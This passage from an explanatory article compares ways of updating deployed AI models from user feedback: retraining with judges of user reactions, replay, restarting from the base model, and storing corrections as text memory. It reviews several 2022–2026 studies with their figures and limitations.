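The four surviving runs with the third reader then got worse. They scored 53 to 60 on day 14, 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, by which time they were no better than self-judging models. Yet only 2% to 10% of the attempts they learned from had failed. The third reader rejected so many unclear reactions that these runs had about two accepted attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the runs with the true outcome.

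Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because in runs with the first reader the model learned from no more than seven attempts in two weeks and mostly kept its gains for that long. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day would test the effect of a shortage directly.

The preference pairs are another possible cause. At about two accepted attempts a day, 60 days produce fewer than 150 pairs if each retry makes one. No pair would have dropped out of the replay, and pairs from the first week could have been in training for more than 50 nights. Each morning's new reference model would have reset their margins to zero. The runs with the true outcome had no retries and therefore no pairs. Kongsilp did not test the true outcome with pairs or self-judging without them, so DPO, rather than the judge, may explain part of the gap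 between the two conditions.

### When the user can't see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database the customer can't see. The models practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days and never on telecom tasks. There were no retries in this test, so all the training was SFT.

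The third reader generally understood the customers correctly, but the customers were often wrong. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights, then thanked it even though it hadn't done so. Of the conversations the models learned from, 80% were failures. The table shows the share of test tasks that the 1.7B model completed on the first and last day, averaged over three runs.

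| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Reaction reader, version 3 | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The model got worse at telecom even when training used the true outcome. About three quarters of the successful conversations were about airlines, where the model already did best, so training may have narrowed its abilities. Changes of less than about 10 points are within the noise, and Kongsilp didn't run a model without this training for comparison.

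For the shop, a customer's thanks is therefore poor evidence that a refund date was right, because the customer may not know the policy. An employee with the policy on screen can check the date.

### How far the results reach

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Excluding the true-outcome runs, the correlation was −0.61. Part of the correlation is circular, since a collapsed model can add only failed attempts to its training examples.

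The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one, which never learned from anything, scored 6.

The models also learned a very simple skill, which was mostly to press the buy button. Before training, they completed a purchase in only 19% of test tasks. After 14 days with the true outcome, they did so in 99%, but the average quality of a purchase fell slightly, from 67 to 63. A model can learn such a skill from a few examples and may lose it just as easily, so the results might differ for skills like writing better or giving more accurate refund dates. Larger models might also judge themselves better. Since the models wrote all the retries, no pair contained an answer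 written by a user.

### Replaying earlier examples

The usual defence against forgetting is replay, which means training again on earlier examples. Kongsilp's loop replayed the most recent ones, which protects an old skill only as long as examples of it keep appearing in the log. The shop would do better to choose examples by subject, so that a month of questions about delivery doesn't push out the few about warranties.

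It may also help to replay the model's own recent answers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the current model answer prompts from earlier tasks, then mixes the answers the model is most confident in into the next round of training. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on a series of tasks without replay, its accuracy on earlier ones fell by 13.93 points on average. With a replay budget of 1%, this method reduced the drop to 2.29 points, compared with about 4.2 for ordinary replay. The method did worse than ordinary replay when poor answers were kept, so someone still has to check the answers before they are reused. Otherwise, retraining could reinforce a confident mistake, such as the wrong refund period.

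*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) drew half of its preference-training data from general pairs and found almost no change on six general benchmarks during that stage. It didn't test how much of this stability came from replaying those general pairs. *Thomson* (2026) reports that simple SFT could quickly damage general ability even with replay, while DPO was much more robust. Both papers cover only a stage or two of training, so they are weak evidence about a year of monthly rounds.

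### Restarting from the base model

A developer can avoid most accumulated drift by retraining the original model on an updated set of examples for every release. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) automated this with a language model that sorts a deployed model's failures by cause, sets aside those that training can't fix, assembles new training data and checks the result before release.

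The training data has three parts:

- 40% to 60% correct answers, including corrected versions of the failures
- 25% to 35% similar-looking inputs that need a different answer, such as a warranty question to go with a refund question
- 10% to 20% replay from the previous training set

Restarting makes a bad release easy to reverse, because retraining on the earlier dataset restores the earlier behaviour. However, a restarted model isn't trained on any old corrections that the new dataset leaves out, so the shop should keep every verified correction in the dataset, not just a tenth of them. Restarting also gives DPO the same reference model each time, which helped in Shaikh and colleagues' work on personal writing style.

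A new model must then get at least 96% (the default threshold) of the logged failures right, and it can get no more than two answers wrong that the old model got right. It must also pass the same check on the previous release's test set. In one case, a model that sorted customer requests by intent had failed on 453 of 2,999 requests. The retrained model got 450 of the 453 right, along with 197 of 198 that had been right before. The system then added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining failures, but accuracy on the 453 fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system restored the earlier version.

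The paper describes the result as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all requests and the second covers only previous failures. The training set also contained corrected failures from the same log, so the second figure partly measures memorization. The limit of two lost answers isn't very strict, because with 198 questions, a model that gets 1% of previously correct answers wrong would still pass about two times in three.

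Atreja and colleagues also compared their system with retraining on everything in the log. They generated logs in which 15%, then 25%, then 40% of the examples were harmful, such as maths problems with a changed number or a false premise. Over these three stages, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems rose from 75.9% to 81.2% with their system and fell from 71.6% to 64.7% with plain retraining. Accuracy couldn't fall with their system, because it kept the old model whenever a new one did worse. Plain retraining had no such check and trained on some wrong answers that nobody had reviewed.

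A second test removed that disadvantage by giving every example a corrected answer.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | All test questions | Noisy questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| Everything, 40% of it harmful | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Clean examples only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Pioneer Agent's selection | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

Most of the advantage over plain retraining came from leaving out harmful examples. The elaborate selection added one more point overall, or about six of the 572 questions. The system trains with SFT and doesn't support DPO, so its results aren't evidence about repeated training on preference pairs. Its developers also designed the benchmark.

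### Keeping corrections outside the weights

The shop could also leave the model unchanged and store its corrections as text. When a customer asks about a refund, software would find the relevant correction and add it to the prompt.

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, an early system of this kind that answered multiple-choice science questions and showed its reasons. Users corrected the reasons instead of the answer. If TeachMe claimed that a magnet attracts a penny, the user could add that magnets don't attract copper. TeachMe stored that sentence and could retrieve it later for a question about a copper pan.

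Eight real users each corrected the system's answers to five questions, which took them 19 minutes on average. The score on 26 unseen questions about the same five facts rose from 38% to 55%. Of 208 answers across the eight users, 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In one case, the question was about gills, but the system retrieved a note about animals that navigate by magnetic patterns and changed its answer from salmon to penguins. Retrieval was also the main weakness in a larger test with a simulated user. In 27 of 50 failures, the fact the system needed was in memory but the search missed it.

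Facts are easy to write down, but a user who keeps shortening emails may never say why. CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues developed, infers the reason:

1. After a substantial edit, GPT-4 writes a short description of the preference behind it, such as "bullet points, brief".
2. The software stores the description along with a numerical representation of the document.
3. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, up to five, and GPT-4 combines their descriptions into one.
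4. That description goes into the prompt for the next draft.

Over 200 documents, this reduced a simulated user's editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Inferring a single preference for all kinds of documents increased the editing of summaries by up to 35% compared with no learning. A wrong description can also persist. For research abstracts, the simulated user wanted tweets with emojis, but CIPHER's notes specified bullet points in round 20 and still did in round 193. A person can read such a note and delete it, which isn't possible with a habit stored in the weights.

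Misra and colleagues later trained a smaller model on the same two tasks, using at least 10,000 corrections for each. The results show that memory can help after far fewer corrections, but they don't show which approach is better because the models and simulated users were different.

More recent models can use memory in longer tasks. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested customer-service agents on 97 banking tasks, each attempted four times. The agents could always search about 700 policy documents. After a failed attempt, an agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". The shop's rule might be "when a customer asks about a refund, say 14 days from the day we receive the return".

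| Model | Without memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | – | 39.7% |

These are success rates over all four attempts. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. The rules also worked across models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with Mistral Large's.

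But the agents were repeating the same tasks, with a simulated customer who worded things differently. On their first attempt at a task, they did about as well as agents without memory, even when the store already held rules from many other tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that the memory helps when a problem returns, but almost no evidence that it helps with a new one. Even on repeated tasks, Mistral Large solved a task again only 65% of the time after solving it once. The feedback was always correct, each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

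*Jev-DLC* (2026) found a similar limit with a small store of corrections added on top of a frozen model. The store helped most when the same actions came up again, while another personalisation method did better overall at recommending items when those items kept changing.

*Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a deployed support agent that saves solutions to its knowledge base when human analysts step in. It has no button for negative feedback because users use such buttons inconsistently. But it treats a click on "Accept" as strong approval, which could cause trouble if users accept answers they can't check.

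### Memory or retraining?

None of these studies compares memory with retraining on the same human corrections over several months, so the choice between them depends on what each does well.

Memory is better than retraining for the refund period. The shop can change one line when the policy changes, see which employee added it, and keep that line when switching to another model. Retraining requires new tests for every release, and the model may still give the old number in some answers. Cohen and colleagues found that putting a new fact in the prompt led to better answers about its consequences than editing the weights did. Memory also suits small numbers of corrections, since four edited emails are enough to write a note from but too few to train on safely.

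Retraining makes more sense when there are thousands of checked corrections and the lesson is hard to put into words. In the terminology study at SAP, a trained model used the right term more often than a stronger model with the dictionary in its prompt. Training can also help a small model that makes poor use of examples in its prompt, as it helped Mistral 7B imitate people's writing.

A shop could store each correction as a note at first, then retrain from the base model a few times a year on habits that keep coming up. Refund periods and prices would stay in the notes. Before each release, the shop should test the new model with the notes in place, because a model trained to give a refund period of 14 days may ignore a note that lists 10.
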